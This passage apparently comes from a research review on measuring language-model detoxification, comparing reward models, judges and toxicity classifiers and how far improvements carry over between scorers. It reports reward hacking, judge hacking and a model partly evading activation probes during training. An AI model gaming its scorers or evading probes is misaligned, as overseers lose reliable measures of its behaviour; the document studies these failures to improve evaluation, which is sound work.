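Gao and colleagues at OpenAI showed this in 2022 with reward models, which predict which of two answers people would prefer. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the best of n answers, and scored the results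 with the gold model.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n selection, the gold score followed

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, the logarithm of d replaces the d inside the brackets. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, gave higher gold scores.

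One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the proxy gave its highest score, 0.23, to "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Among 100 answers, the proxy gave its highest score, 0.90, to one about a tornado full of sharp debris, which the gold model scored at −0.34. Scores on single questions vary erratically, and the rise and fall in the gold score is clear only in averages over many questions.

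Gao and colleagues point out that independent Gaussian noise cannot explain the fall, because under their formula the true reward always rises with the proxy. They attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after extra words stop helping. In their experiments, a KL penalty made training settle earlier, much as early stopping would, but it did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the original model.

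Aouad and colleagues repeated the best-of-n experiment on newer models, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They found that the best achievable gold score grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons the proxy learned from. Extra data therefore allows more optimisation, but each further increase in the gold score needs far more data.

Gao and colleagues warn that their gold model may share errors with the proxies. Wang (2026) avoided that problem in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* by using school maths problems with known answers. As small language models were trained to satisfy a language model judge, the judge accepted more of their answers, but their accuracy stayed flat or fell. The equivalent in detoxification would be a toxicity score from the training classifier that keeps falling while the text becomes more hostile in ways the classifier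 misses.

### Shared errors in ensembles of reward models

An obvious defence is to train against several reward models at once, so that an output has to score well on all of them. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how well this works. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each five times on the same human preferences, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size.

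Their first experiment is close to the linear model. One reward model picked the best of n summaries, and the others scored its choice. With the largest reward models, picking from 64 summaries raised the selecting model's own score by 2.21. Scores from reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy rose by 89% as much, and scores from those fine-tuned from other copies rose by 76% as much. With only two summaries, the shares were 90% and 76%, so they hardly depended on the number of summaries, as the formula predicts. Even the 76% may overstate the real improvement, because all 25 models were trained on the same preferences.

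In reinforcement learning, the linear pattern broke down for the smallest reward models. The table shows how a larger reward model, used only for evaluation, scored the trained summarisers. A lower penalty weight lets the summariser move further from its starting point.

| Weight of the KL penalty | Trained on one small reward model | Trained on the average of five small ones | Trained on one large reward model |
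|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.97 | −0.96 | −0.74 |
| 0.3 | −0.78 | −0.78 | −0.30 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.37 | 0.79 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.34 | 1.59 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | −0.82 | 1.73 |

With one small reward model, loosening the penalty eventually made the summaries worse than they were under the tightest penalty. Averaging five small reward models reduced this drop in quality but did not prevent it.

The ensembles failed when all their members shared the same error. In one task, training for helpfulness raised the share of answers written as lists to about 50%, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. In another, summaries doubled in length. Every member of the ensemble gave higher scores for these changes, so averaging could not correct them. A language model judge might not have penalized the lists either, since *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found a strong preference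 for structured answers in tests of both reward models and language model judges.

The larger evaluator was also trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it is a related scorer. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a judge that was not trained on that data, a version of Google's PaLM 2 given only a written prompt. By this judge's ratings, further training made the outputs worse in more cases. They concluded that an evaluator trained on the same preference data can overstate how well training has worked. The shared-error model predicts this pattern for s2 and s3.

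### Correlated errors in newer judges

Shared training data is only one source of shared error. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to satisfy rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. One language model checked the criteria during training, and a panel of three stronger models from different companies graded the results.

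When the training checker was weak, the panel exposed errors specific to that checker. On medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% over training. With a strong checker, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

The rubric was a source of shared error, which the panel failed to detect while using it. With the strong checker, panel members applying the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts. When the same three models judged the answers without the rubric, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers scored well on the rubric because they were more complete, but they were also less accurate and much wordier. Changing the instructions affected the result more than using three different judges did. Perspective and the Civil Comments classifiers are in a comparable position because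 their raters followed the same guidelines.

Two classifiers can also share errors because they started from the same pretrained network. According to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), some reward models kept a marked bias from their base model even after training on more than 630,000 preferences. Detoxify's original model and ToxiGen's HateBERT were trained to detect toxicity on different texts, but both are built on BERT, so they could still share some errors.

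Using a second classifier from a different company does not guarantee that its errors will be independent of the first's. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. This happened more often between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models, even when their developers differed.

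Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express the loss as an effective number of judges,

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the actual number and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a correlation of 0.56 on a general benchmark, which makes them worth about 1.4 independent judges. On a safety dataset the correlation was 0.60. Errors of leading models and small open ones had a correlation of only 0.07 on the general benchmark, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. A researcher may have to give up some accuracy to get independence.

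None of these studies tested toxicity classifiers, so how often those classifiers make the same mistakes has to be measured separately. The studies still give a reason to test whether two classifiers make mistakes independently, rather than assume it because they have different names or developers.

### Reading the two scores together

Scores from several points in training are more informative than one pair at the end. If the held-out score falls and then starts to rise while the training score is still falling, the model has probably passed the kind of peak that Gao and colleagues found. Keeping the version with the lowest held-out score means using the held-out classifier to choose the model, so another classifier is then needed to evaluate it fairly.

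The table applies only if the change in each average is larger than random variation between samples. It does not cover the highest of 25 scores, because picking the highest score also favours texts the classifier overrates.

| Change after detoxification | What it can mean | What would help to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores fall | The text is less toxic, or the model has exploited an error that both classifiers make | A scorer with different training data, rating instructions and base model; human ratings |
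| Only the training score falls | The model has exploited the training scorer's private errors, or the held-out scorer measures something else, copes badly with this kind of text or was already near its minimum | The two classifiers' scores on the original model's outputs; the held-out scorer's accuracy on similar text that people have labelled |
| Only the held-out score falls | Training missed its own target and some side effect, such as garbled or off-topic text, lowered the other score; or the text did improve, but the training scorer wrongly penalises the new wording | Fluency and topic checks; human ratings of texts on which the classifiers disagree |

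## How much of the improvement carries over to another classifier?

Measuring how much of the improvement carries over requires toxicity scores from two classifiers, each taken before and after detoxification. Several papers leave out one or two of these four scores. Their results are good evidence that scores from a second classifier will also fall, weaker evidence that that classifier will rank competing methods in the same order, and the weakest evidence of how much the scores will fall.

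### Whether the second score falls at all

Welbl and colleagues ran one of the largest tests, on 100,000 prompts. Their output filter uses a BERT classifier trained on Civil Comments to choose among up to four continuations. The table shows toxicity probability under Perspective for the filter and two other methods, all applied to the same kind of 1.4-billion-parameter model.

| Change to the standard model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
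|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Training data filtered with Perspective, strictest threshold | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Output filtered with BERT | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The BERT filter cut the toxicity figure from Perspective by 64% on toxic prompts and by 89% on non-toxic ones, although it never used a Perspective score. PPLM, which steers the model with a small classifier trained on Jigsaw's 2018 Wikipedia comments, also lowered the figure, but by much less. Filtering the training data with Perspective lowered it less than filtering the output with BERT. In this experiment, the choice of method mattered more than whether the same classifier was used for both detoxification and grading. An output filter acts directly on the text that Perspective grades, while a data filter only changes what the model learns from.

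Cutting every continuation off after 20 tokens can cause errors in both classifiers, because a cut inside a longer word may leave a fragment such as "ass", which can trigger a toxicity classifier. Welbl and colleagues therefore repeated the test with continuations of up to 100 tokens and dropped any unfinished last sentence. The filter worked about as well, reducing toxicity probability from 0.86 to 0.29 on toxic prompts and from 0.37 to 0.02 on non-toxic ones.

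Choosing among four texts optimizes only weakly for the training scorer's ratings, since it moves the distribution of outputs by at most ln 4 − 3/4, or about 0.64 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural). Faal and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 by reinforcement learning with a Civil Comments classifier as the reward, set their penalty to allow about 18 nats. Toxicity as measured by Perspective still fell sharply. On non-toxic prompts, toxicity probability dropped from 0.234 to 0.005, an even larger relative fall than on toxic prompts.

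In both studies, the training scorer and the grader were based on Jigsaw's ratings. In *UniDetox*, Lu and colleagues instead took their training signal from the hateful statements in the Dynabench dataset. The detoxified models continued 940 statements from ToxiGen, and both Perspective and Detoxify's original model, toxic-bert, scored the continuations.

For Meta's language model OPT-6.7B, toxicity probability fell from 0.78 to 0.28 under Detoxify and from 0.68 to 0.13 under Perspective on prompts about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, the same subjects as the hateful statements. On prompts about disability, which those statements did not cover, it fell from 0.82 to 0.17 under Detoxify and from 0.67 to 0.06 under Perspective.

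The two classifiers also gave consistent results for Task Arithmetic, a method that failed. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on toxic text and subtracts the resulting change from the original model's weights. Llama 2's scores stayed at 0.58 under Detoxify and 0.42 under Perspective.

Even when both classifiers score the text as less toxic, their scores don't show how it changed. After OPT was trained on the UniDetox text, its continuations became less varied. The number of distinct three-word sequences, relative to length, fell from 0.44 to 0.30. In the paper's samples, the detoxified GPT-2 XL and OPT both continue one prompt with the same sentence about a new study released on Wednesday. Both classifiers would probably give low toxicity scores to text that reads like a news report. The reduction in toxicity may be real, but part of it comes from the model covering fewer subjects and varying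 its wording less.

In these results, toxicity scores from different classifiers rarely move in clearly different directions. In one exception, Lu and colleagues placed a short instruction to be respectful before the prompt. On disability prompts, this raised GPT-2 XL's toxicity probability from 0.41 to 0.49 under Detoxify but barely changed it under Perspective (0.25 versus 0.26).

The reported results for LM-Steer, which shifts the model's internal representations of words, differ more starkly between classifiers, but probably because of a copying error. On the same model and prompts, its toxicity probability improved from 0.41 to 0.32 under Detoxify and worsened from 0.26 to 0.32 under Perspective. However, the paper prints the same Perspective figures for LM-Steer on disability prompts as on the other prompts, for both metrics, and no other method's figures repeat like this.

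### How large the second fall is

The transfer ratio is the relative improvement on the held-out scorer divided by the relative improvement on the training scorer. A ratio of 1 means both scores fell by the same percentage, while 0.5 means the percentage drop in the held-out score was half that in the training score.

Welbl and colleagues' results tables list Perspective's scores but not BERT's, so they give only a lower limit for the ratio. If BERT's toxicity probability had dropped to zero, the largest possible drop, the ratio would be 0.64 on toxic prompts and 0.89 on non-toxic ones. Any smaller drop would make it higher. The same reasoning puts the ratio for Faal and colleagues at 0.94 or more on toxic prompts and 0.98 or more on non-toxic ones.

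These limits are evidence that the language models did not mainly exploit errors specific to the training classifier, because Perspective's scores would then have moved much less. The limits don't show whether the models exploited errors that BERT and Perspective share.

*UniDetox* reports all four numbers, although Detoxify was a training scorer there only in a weak sense. It did not reward, filter or steer the models. Lu and colleagues used its scores on GPT-2 XL to choose how many steps to train for, and then applied the same setting to the other models. For OPT-6.7B, the calculation is:

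improvement on Detoxify = (0.78 − 0.28) / 0.78 = 0.64

improvement on Perspective = (0.68 − 0.13) / 0.68 = 0.81

transfer ratio = 0.81 / 0.64 = 1.26

By this measure, the improvement was larger on the second classifier, but by expected maximum toxicity it was slightly smaller. That metric fell from 0.76 to 0.31 (59%) under Detoxify and from 0.64 to 0.28 (56%) under Perspective. The ratio of the Perspective reduction to the Detoxify reduction is 0.95. Both calculations use the same texts and classifiers, so the difference comes from the metric.

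The next table gives both ratios for several methods that Lu and colleagues tested, on the prompts about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. The UniDetox rows use the higher of the paper's two learning rates.

| Model and method | Toxicity probability, Detoxify | Toxicity probability, Perspective | Ratio from toxicity probability | Ratio from expected maximum toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
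| OPT-6.7B, UniDetox | 0.78 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.13 | 1.26 | 0.95 |
| OPT-6.7B, Task Arithmetic | 0.78 → 0.58 | 0.68 → 0.44 | 1.38 | 0.83 |
| Falcon-7B, UniDetox | 0.60 → 0.33 | 0.44 → 0.17 | 1.36 | 0.93 |
| Falcon-7B, DExperts | 0.60 → 0.30 | 0.44 → 0.11 | 1.50 | 1.09 |
| Falcon-7B, LM-Steer | 0.60 → 0.37 | 0.44 → 0.19 | 1.48 | 1.00 |
| Llama 2 7B, UniDetox | 0.58 → 0.29 | 0.42 → 0.14 | 1.33 | 0.93 |
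| Llama 2 7B, DExperts | 0.58 → 0.45 | 0.42 → 0.26 | 1.70 | 0.89 |
| Llama 2 7B, LM-Steer | 0.58 → 0.47 | 0.42 → 0.19 | 2.89 | 1.48 |

Every ratio based on toxicity probability is above 1, mostly because Perspective's scores started lower, so a similar absolute fall is a larger percentage. With UniDetox, the absolute falls under the two classifiers were 0.50 and 0.55 for OPT, 0.27 and 0.27 for Falcon, and 0.29 and 0.28 for Llama 2. The ratio is also unstable when a method hardly changes the first classifier's score, as with LM-Steer on Llama 2, because a small change in the denominator then changes the ratio a lot.

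Another cause of the gap between the last two columns is that Detoxify seems to score most texts near 0 or 1. If every score were exactly 0 or 1, a prompt's highest score would be 1 when any continuation was toxic and 0 otherwise, so the two metrics would be equal. Under Detoxify they are nearly equal. OPT scored 0.78 and 0.76 before detoxification, and 0.28 and 0.31 after.

Perspective gives more scores in the middle of the range. If a prompt's worst continuation drops from 0.55 to 0.35, toxicity probability counts the prompt as fixed, while expected maximum toxicity records a modest change.

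Troshin and colleagues report results with the same pattern. They steered GPT-2 Large with small reward models trained on Jigsaw data, and graded the output with Perspective and with an open RoBERTa classifier by Nicholas Kluge Corrêa. Neither grader was the training scorer, and the tables don't include an unguided model, but they show what happens as the guidance gets stronger. With the original reward model from *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, raising the weight β from 10 to 100 had these effects:

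| Metric | Perspective | RoBERTa classifier | RoBERTa's relative fall divided by Perspective's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity probability | 0.077 → 0.005 | 0.223 → 0.052 | 0.82 |
| Expected maximum toxicity | 0.265 → 0.149 | 0.242 → 0.072 | 1.60 |

The improvement looks smaller on the other classifier in the first row but larger in the second. The measured toxicity levels also differ. At a β of 100, the RoBERTa classifier found a toxic continuation for about ten times as many prompts as Perspective did. A toxicity probability of 0.5% under Perspective therefore doesn't show that the model is toxic for only one prompt in 200.

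A stricter test of how much improvement carries over needs a method that optimises the training scorer directly. TIDE, the method in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, does this with Perspective, and the paper then rescored the same continuations with Detoxify. The table gives the highest score among three continuations, averaged over 1,199 especially difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. It also includes *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (RAD), at the setting whose fluency was closest to TIDE's.

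| Model | Perspective: original | Perspective: TIDE | Perspective: RAD | Detoxify: TIDE | Detoxify: RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.572 | 0.184 | 0.194 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.341 | 0.144 | 0.275 | 0.091 | 0.237 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.547 | 0.151 | 0.206 | 0.112 | 0.145 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.591 | 0.156 | 0.209 | 0.114 | 0.121 |

The paper doesn't list the original models' Detoxify scores but describes them as comparable to the Perspective scores, so the ratio is approximate. If GPT-2's starting score was the same under both classifiers, its score fell by 74% under Perspective and 81% under Detoxify, a ratio of about 1.1. The ratio would be below 1 only if GPT-2's starting Detoxify score was below about 0.43. This suggests that little of TIDE's improvement came from errors peculiar to Perspective.

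However, TIDE optimises against Perspective far less than a full run of reinforcement learning does. Each step scores between 9 and 17 continuations, and the search usually stops after two or three steps, so TIDE scores about 15 to 55 texts for each output. A ratio near 1 for TIDE is therefore weak evidence about Quark, which trained a model on Perspective's scores over many rounds.

The paper also doesn't report a Detoxify score for its most striking result. When GPT-2 wrote 25 more varied continuations for each prompt, TIDE cut toxicity probability from 0.991 to zero. The paper measured this drop with Perspective, and TIDE's stopping rule uses the same 0.5 threshold as the metric. Detoxify's toxicity probability for the same texts would show how much of the result depends on the stopping rule.

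### Whether methods keep their order

Developers often use these scores to choose between methods, and for that purpose the methods' ranking matters more than the size of the fall. TIDE beat *Reward-Augmented Decoding* on all four models under both classifiers, but switching to Detoxify narrowed its lead on three of them. The lead shrank from 0.053 to 0.007 on GPT-2 but grew slightly on Qwen3, from 0.131 to 0.146.

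Three things could explain why the gap between TIDE and *Reward-Augmented Decoding* narrows under Detoxify. TIDE loses the advantage of being scored by the classifier it was optimised against. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* may gain an advantage, because its reward model was trained on Jigsaw's ratings, as Detoxify was. Detoxify also gives both methods lower scores, which leaves less room for a gap. The published figures don't show how much each one contributes.

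In *UniDetox*, large differences between methods remained when the classifier changed. UniDetox had the lowest toxicity probability on OPT and Llama 2 under both Detoxify and Perspective. On Falcon, DExperts beat it by 0.30 to 0.33 under Detoxify and by 0.11 to 0.17 under Perspective, although Lu and colleagues describe UniDetox as the best method on all three models.

Comparisons between methods with close scores were less consistent across classifiers. On Llama 2, DExperts and LM-Steer were nearly tied under Detoxify, at 0.45 and 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across five runs. Under Perspective, LM-Steer was clearly ahead, at 0.19 compared with 0.26 for DExperts, with a standard deviation of 0.01. For OPT on the disability prompts, Task Arithmetic and UniDetox at its lower learning rate tied at 0.56 under Detoxify but scored 0.40 and 0.28 under Perspective.

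Lu and colleagues' tuning may have affected these comparisons. They tuned DExperts, LM-Steer and Task Arithmetic separately on each model, choosing the settings with the lowest Detoxify toxicity that kept the text acceptably fluent, but they tuned UniDetox only on GPT-2 XL. Selecting settings by Detoxify would, if anything, have favored the competing methods, so UniDetox's wins on OPT and Llama 2 are somewhat more convincing than they look.

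Troshin and colleagues wrote that their open classifier gave the "same relative results" as Perspective. This is right for Llama 2. They compared the original type of reward model with a faster copy at five strengths of guidance, on models of two sizes. The original had the lower expected maximum toxicity in all ten comparisons under both classifiers.

For GPT-2, the order sometimes changed. Troshin and colleagues tested a third reward model on GPT-2, with the faster design but trained directly on Jigsaw's human ratings. The table shows expected maximum toxicity at a β of 200, along with perplexity (lower means more fluent text).

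| Reward model | Perspective | RoBERTa classifier | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast version trained on human ratings | 0.113 | 0.056 | 25.3 |
| Original from *Reward-Augmented Decoding* | 0.115 | 0.039 | 15.0 |
| Fast copy of the original | 0.117 | 0.038 | 15.8 |

The RoBERTa classifier puts the three versions in the reverse of Perspective's order, but Perspective's scores differ so little that they are best treated as tied. Under the RoBERTa classifier, the version trained on human ratings has a toxicity score almost 50% higher than the other two. One explanation is that a guide trained directly on Jigsaw's ratings scores better under Perspective because Perspective also learned from Jigsaw's raters. Another is that this version's text was much less fluent, and the RoBERTa classifier may score garbled text differently.

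A second classifier is therefore most useful for checking close results. These studies suggest that it will usually rank two methods in the same order as the first classifier if one method's toxicity score is half the other's. The order may depend on the classifier if the scores differ by only 0.01 or 0.02.

### Scorers trained on separate portions of the data

Researchers can also create a held-out classifier from a single dataset. They train several classifiers of the same kind on separate portions of the data, use some to detoxify the model, and keep the others to evaluate it. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, did this with probes, small linear classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input instead of its text.

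Wehner and Fritz had Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without safety training, respond to toxic comments from Civil Comments. They labelled the responses with Unitary's RoBERTa toxicity classifier and trained each probe on a different set of 500 labelled responses. The model then wrote five responses to each of 10,000 comments, and they trained it to prefer the response with the lowest probe score to the one with the highest.

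Unitary's classifier had called 23% of the original model's responses toxic. On 100 new comments, it called 14% of responses toxic after training with one probe, 15% after training with the average of ten probes, and 11% after training on the classifier's own scores. The last model had the advantage of being evaluated with the classifier it was trained on, but a difference of three or four responses in 100, from a single training run, is too small to interpret.

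Wehner and Fritz used held-out probes to test whether the model had learned to hide toxicity from the probe used to train it. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen toxic response higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Trained with | AUC of the training probes | AUC of the held-out probes | AUC of new probes trained afterwards |
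|---|---|---|---|
| Unitary's classifier | none used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

After training with probes, the probes used for training still distinguished toxic responses from harmless ones, so the model had not learned to evade them. Surprisingly, detection got worse when the training signal came from the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training with probes favors keeping the internal features that the probes use. The toxic responses that remained after classifier training may also have been fewer and more borderline, and so harder to detect.

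These results don't give a transfer ratio, because AUC measures how well a probe ranks responses and can stay the same while the average score falls a lot.

In a second experiment, Wehner and Fritz trained the model to imitate toxic comments and added a penalty whenever a probe detected toxicity in its activations. The share of toxic responses rose from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it.

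The model in this experiment showed signs of slight evasion. The training probes' AUC fell from 0.974 without the penalty to between 0.942 and 0.958 with it. The AUC of the held-out probes, which never contributed to the penalty, also fell slightly, from 0.957 to between 0.943 and 0.947. New probes trained afterwards recovered most or all of the loss. The model's evasion of one set of probes thus seems to have partly carried over to others trained on separate data, though these differences also come from a single run.

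A split of this kind protects against accidents of sampling, such as a word that happened to occur mostly in toxic texts in one portion, but not against errors in the labels. Unitary's classifier labelled the examples for every probe, so if it consistently misjudges some kind of text, all the probes would learn the same error. Dividing Jigsaw's comments in half and training one classifier on each half would have the same weakness, because the same pool of raters labelled both halves using the same instructions.

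### How many of the pairs are independent

Most of these studies compare classifiers that learned from Jigsaw's ratings, directly or through another classifier.

| Study | What drove the detoxification | What graded the result | Link through Jigsaw's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welbl and colleagues, output filter | BERT trained on Civil Comments | Perspective | Yes |
| Welbl and colleagues, PPLM | Small classifier trained on Wikipedia comments | Perspective | Yes |
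| Faal and colleagues | BERT trained on Civil Comments | Perspective | Yes |
| *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* | Perspective | Detoxify | Yes |
| Wehner and Fritz | Probes with labels from Unitary's classifier | Unitary's classifier and held-out probes | Yes |
| Troshin and colleagues | Reward models trained on Civil Comments, or copied from one that was | Perspective and a RoBERTa classifier | Yes for Perspective; not established for RoBERTa |
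| Lu and colleagues, *UniDetox* | Hateful statements by trained annotators; Detoxify only to choose settings | Detoxify and Perspective | Between the two graders, but not with the hateful statements |

In the first five rows, a transfer ratio near 1 could reflect either a real improvement or an error that both classifiers learned from Jigsaw's raters.

*UniDetox* gives the best evidence that improvements can carry over between sources, because its training signal did not come from Jigsaw's ratings and toxicity scores still fell by a large amount on both classifiers. The two classifiers are related, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent classifiers would be.

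No row has a grader known to have been trained on ratings from different people than the training classifier was. The RoBERTa classifier that Troshin and colleagues used might be one, but its name and base model don't show what data it was trained on. It is also the grader that ranked the three GPT-2 reward models in the opposite order from Perspective.

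## Do classifiers trained on Jigsaw data make the same errors?

Several studies have measured agreement between these classifiers, and most found it to be high. But the value of a held-out scorer depends on how often it and the training classifier misjudge the same text. The published comparisons don't measure that, though some measure something similar.

### How closely the classifiers agree

Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, wanted an open classifier to replace Perspective, because Jigsaw can change the API without notice. They compared seven candidates with it using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two sets of labels after allowing for chance:

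kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose one classifier labels 50 of 100 texts toxic, another labels 40 of them toxic, and they agree on 80. If they assigned labels at random at these rates, both would label 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of texts toxic and 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% non-toxic, so they would agree on 50%. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

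Perspective flagged 55.7% of the texts in the comparison as toxic. The last column of the table is calculated from the shares of texts flagged and gives the highest kappa each classifier could have reached while flagging as many texts as it did.

| Training data | Texts flagged | Kappa with Perspective | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw's three competitions (s-nlp's RoBERTa) | 41.2% | 0.66 | 0.72 |
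| OLID, a set of offensive social media posts | 75.6% | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| A collection of 13 hate speech datasets | 17.1% | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| hate_speech18 | 18.6% | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| MLMA, a hate speech dataset | 87.8% | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Davidson hate speech dataset (2017) | 37.5% | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Founta dataset of abusive tweets (2018) | 6.0% | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The classifier trained on Jigsaw data agreed with Perspective far more than most of the others did, but some of the low kappas are weak evidence about errors. The Founta classifier flagged so few texts that its kappa could not have exceeded 0.10, even if it had ranked every text exactly as Perspective did. A lower threshold might have raised its kappa a lot. The Davidson classifier, by contrast, flagged almost as many texts as s-nlp's classifier, yet its kappa was only 0.09 out of a possible 0.65, so it must have flagged largely different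 texts.

The OLID classifier is the most informative of the seven. It has no reported link to Jigsaw, but it detects offensive language in general, which is close to Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, while most of the others detect hate speech. It reached about 80% of its highest possible kappa, compared with about 90% for s-nlp's classifier. Much of the agreement with Perspective may therefore come from detecting the same kind of text, regardless of who labelled the examples. This is only one classifier, but its result suggests that Jigsaw's data may not explain the whole gap between 0.66 and 0.01.

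Other studies compare the scores themselves instead of yes-or-no decisions. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) detoxified Google's Gemma-2-2B by switching off an internal feature linked to toxic language. Detoxify and Perspective scores for the resulting text had a Pearson correlation of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Goyal and colleagues conclude that their findings are not an artefact of the classifier they chose. The correlation makes it unlikely that an error specific to Detoxify explains the findings, but an error that Perspective shares could still explain them.

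*The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz, 2024) found that on US political tweets, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.85 with Detoxify's and at 0.72 with those of OpenAI's moderation endpoint. The endpoint gives no overall toxicity score, so the paper used its highest category score. A tweet can therefore score high for something other than rudeness, which would lower the correlation even if neither classifier made a mistake.

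### From agreement to shared errors

Two good classifiers agree mostly because both are right. To find out how often they are both wrong, researchers need human labels for the same texts. With yes-or-no decisions, exactly one of the two classifiers is wrong whenever they disagree, so

share of texts both get wrong = (error rate of A + error rate of B − disagreement rate) / 2

Suppose each classifier is wrong about 10% of texts. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about 1% of texts, and they would agree on 82%. If they instead agree on 94%, they disagree on 6%, so both are wrong about (10 + 10 − 6) / 2 = 7% of texts, which is 70% of each classifier's errors. For the same accuracy, higher agreement means that the second classifier catches fewer of the first one's mistakes.

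*Why So Toxic?* (2022), a study of chatbots, provides most of the numbers needed for this calculation. Three of its authors labelled 950 sentences, and Perspective's decisions matched the majority label on 92.9% of them. Few of the sentences were toxic, so that figure makes the classifier look better than it is.

| Classifier | Flagged sentences that people called toxic | Toxic sentences that it flagged | Agreement with Perspective |
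|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 53% | 64% | – |
| toxic-bert | 43% | 65% | 96% |
| Dialogue safety classifier | 78% | 27% | 79% |

These figures imply that Perspective was wrong about 7% of the labelled sentences and toxic-bert about 9%. If the two disagreed on only 4% of the sentences, both were wrong about roughly 6%, so toxic-bert was also wrong about almost nine-tenths of the sentences Perspective got wrong. If their errors were independent, that share would have been less than a fifth.

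This estimate assumes that Perspective and toxic-bert agree on 96% of the labelled sentences, but that figure may have been measured on other texts, because another reported figure doesn't fit the labelled sentences. Perspective and the dialogue safety classifier reportedly disagree 21% of the time, but they flagged too few of the labelled sentences to disagree on more than about 12% of them. If Perspective and toxic-bert agreed on only 90% of the labelled sentences, toxic-bert would share a little under half of Perspective's errors, which is still well above the share expected if their errors were independent.

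Mistakes in the human labels can also make classifiers look more alike than they are. If people mislabel a text and both classifiers get it right, the calculation counts this as a shared error. He, Zannettou and colleagues (2023), in *You Only Prompt Once*, examined 20 election tweets that their classifier had apparently misclassified, and judged the human label to be wrong in half of them.

In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021) relabelled 100 comments from Jigsaw's data themselves. Perspective and Detoxify's unbiased model matched Jigsaw's original labels more closely than the new ones. Arhin and colleagues attribute this to both classifiers having been trained on Jigsaw data. If they are right, both classifiers tend to reproduce the judgments of Jigsaw's raters on comments that readers disagree about. This is weak evidence because only nine of the comments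 were toxic by the original labels, and Detoxify may have been trained on some of the 100.

### Perspective's blind spots

*Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) introduces SASS, a benchmark of 250 short texts designed to expose Perspective's weaknesses. Eight of its ten categories contain hostile or manipulative remarks that use few offensive words, one contains harmless remarks that look toxic, and one contains neutral sentences. For six of the categories, the table shows the average human and Perspective scores and the share of texts that GPT-3 classified as toxic when given two examples.

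| Category | People | Perspective | Share flagged by GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual harassment | 80% | 22% | 32% |
| Stereotyping | 81% | 32% | 40% |
| Excluding people | 84% | 23% | 64% |
| Blackmail | 68% | 16% | 69% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 5% | 81% | 79% |
| Neutral | 1% | 10% | 28% |

One of the sexual harassment texts compliments someone's dress and adds that they would probably look even better without it. Perspective scored it 0.23. Most of the harmless look-alikes are friendly or excited remarks with a swear word in them. Perspective classified all 18 texts with swear words as toxic.

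These gaps exaggerate how often Perspective fails. For each category, Piedras and colleagues tested 15 of the 25 texts on Perspective as they wrote them and kept a toxic text only if it scored below 0.5. The "people" are the three authors, who assumed that the writer was malicious and that the context made the remark worse. SASS shows that these errors occur, but it can't show how often they occur in ordinary text.

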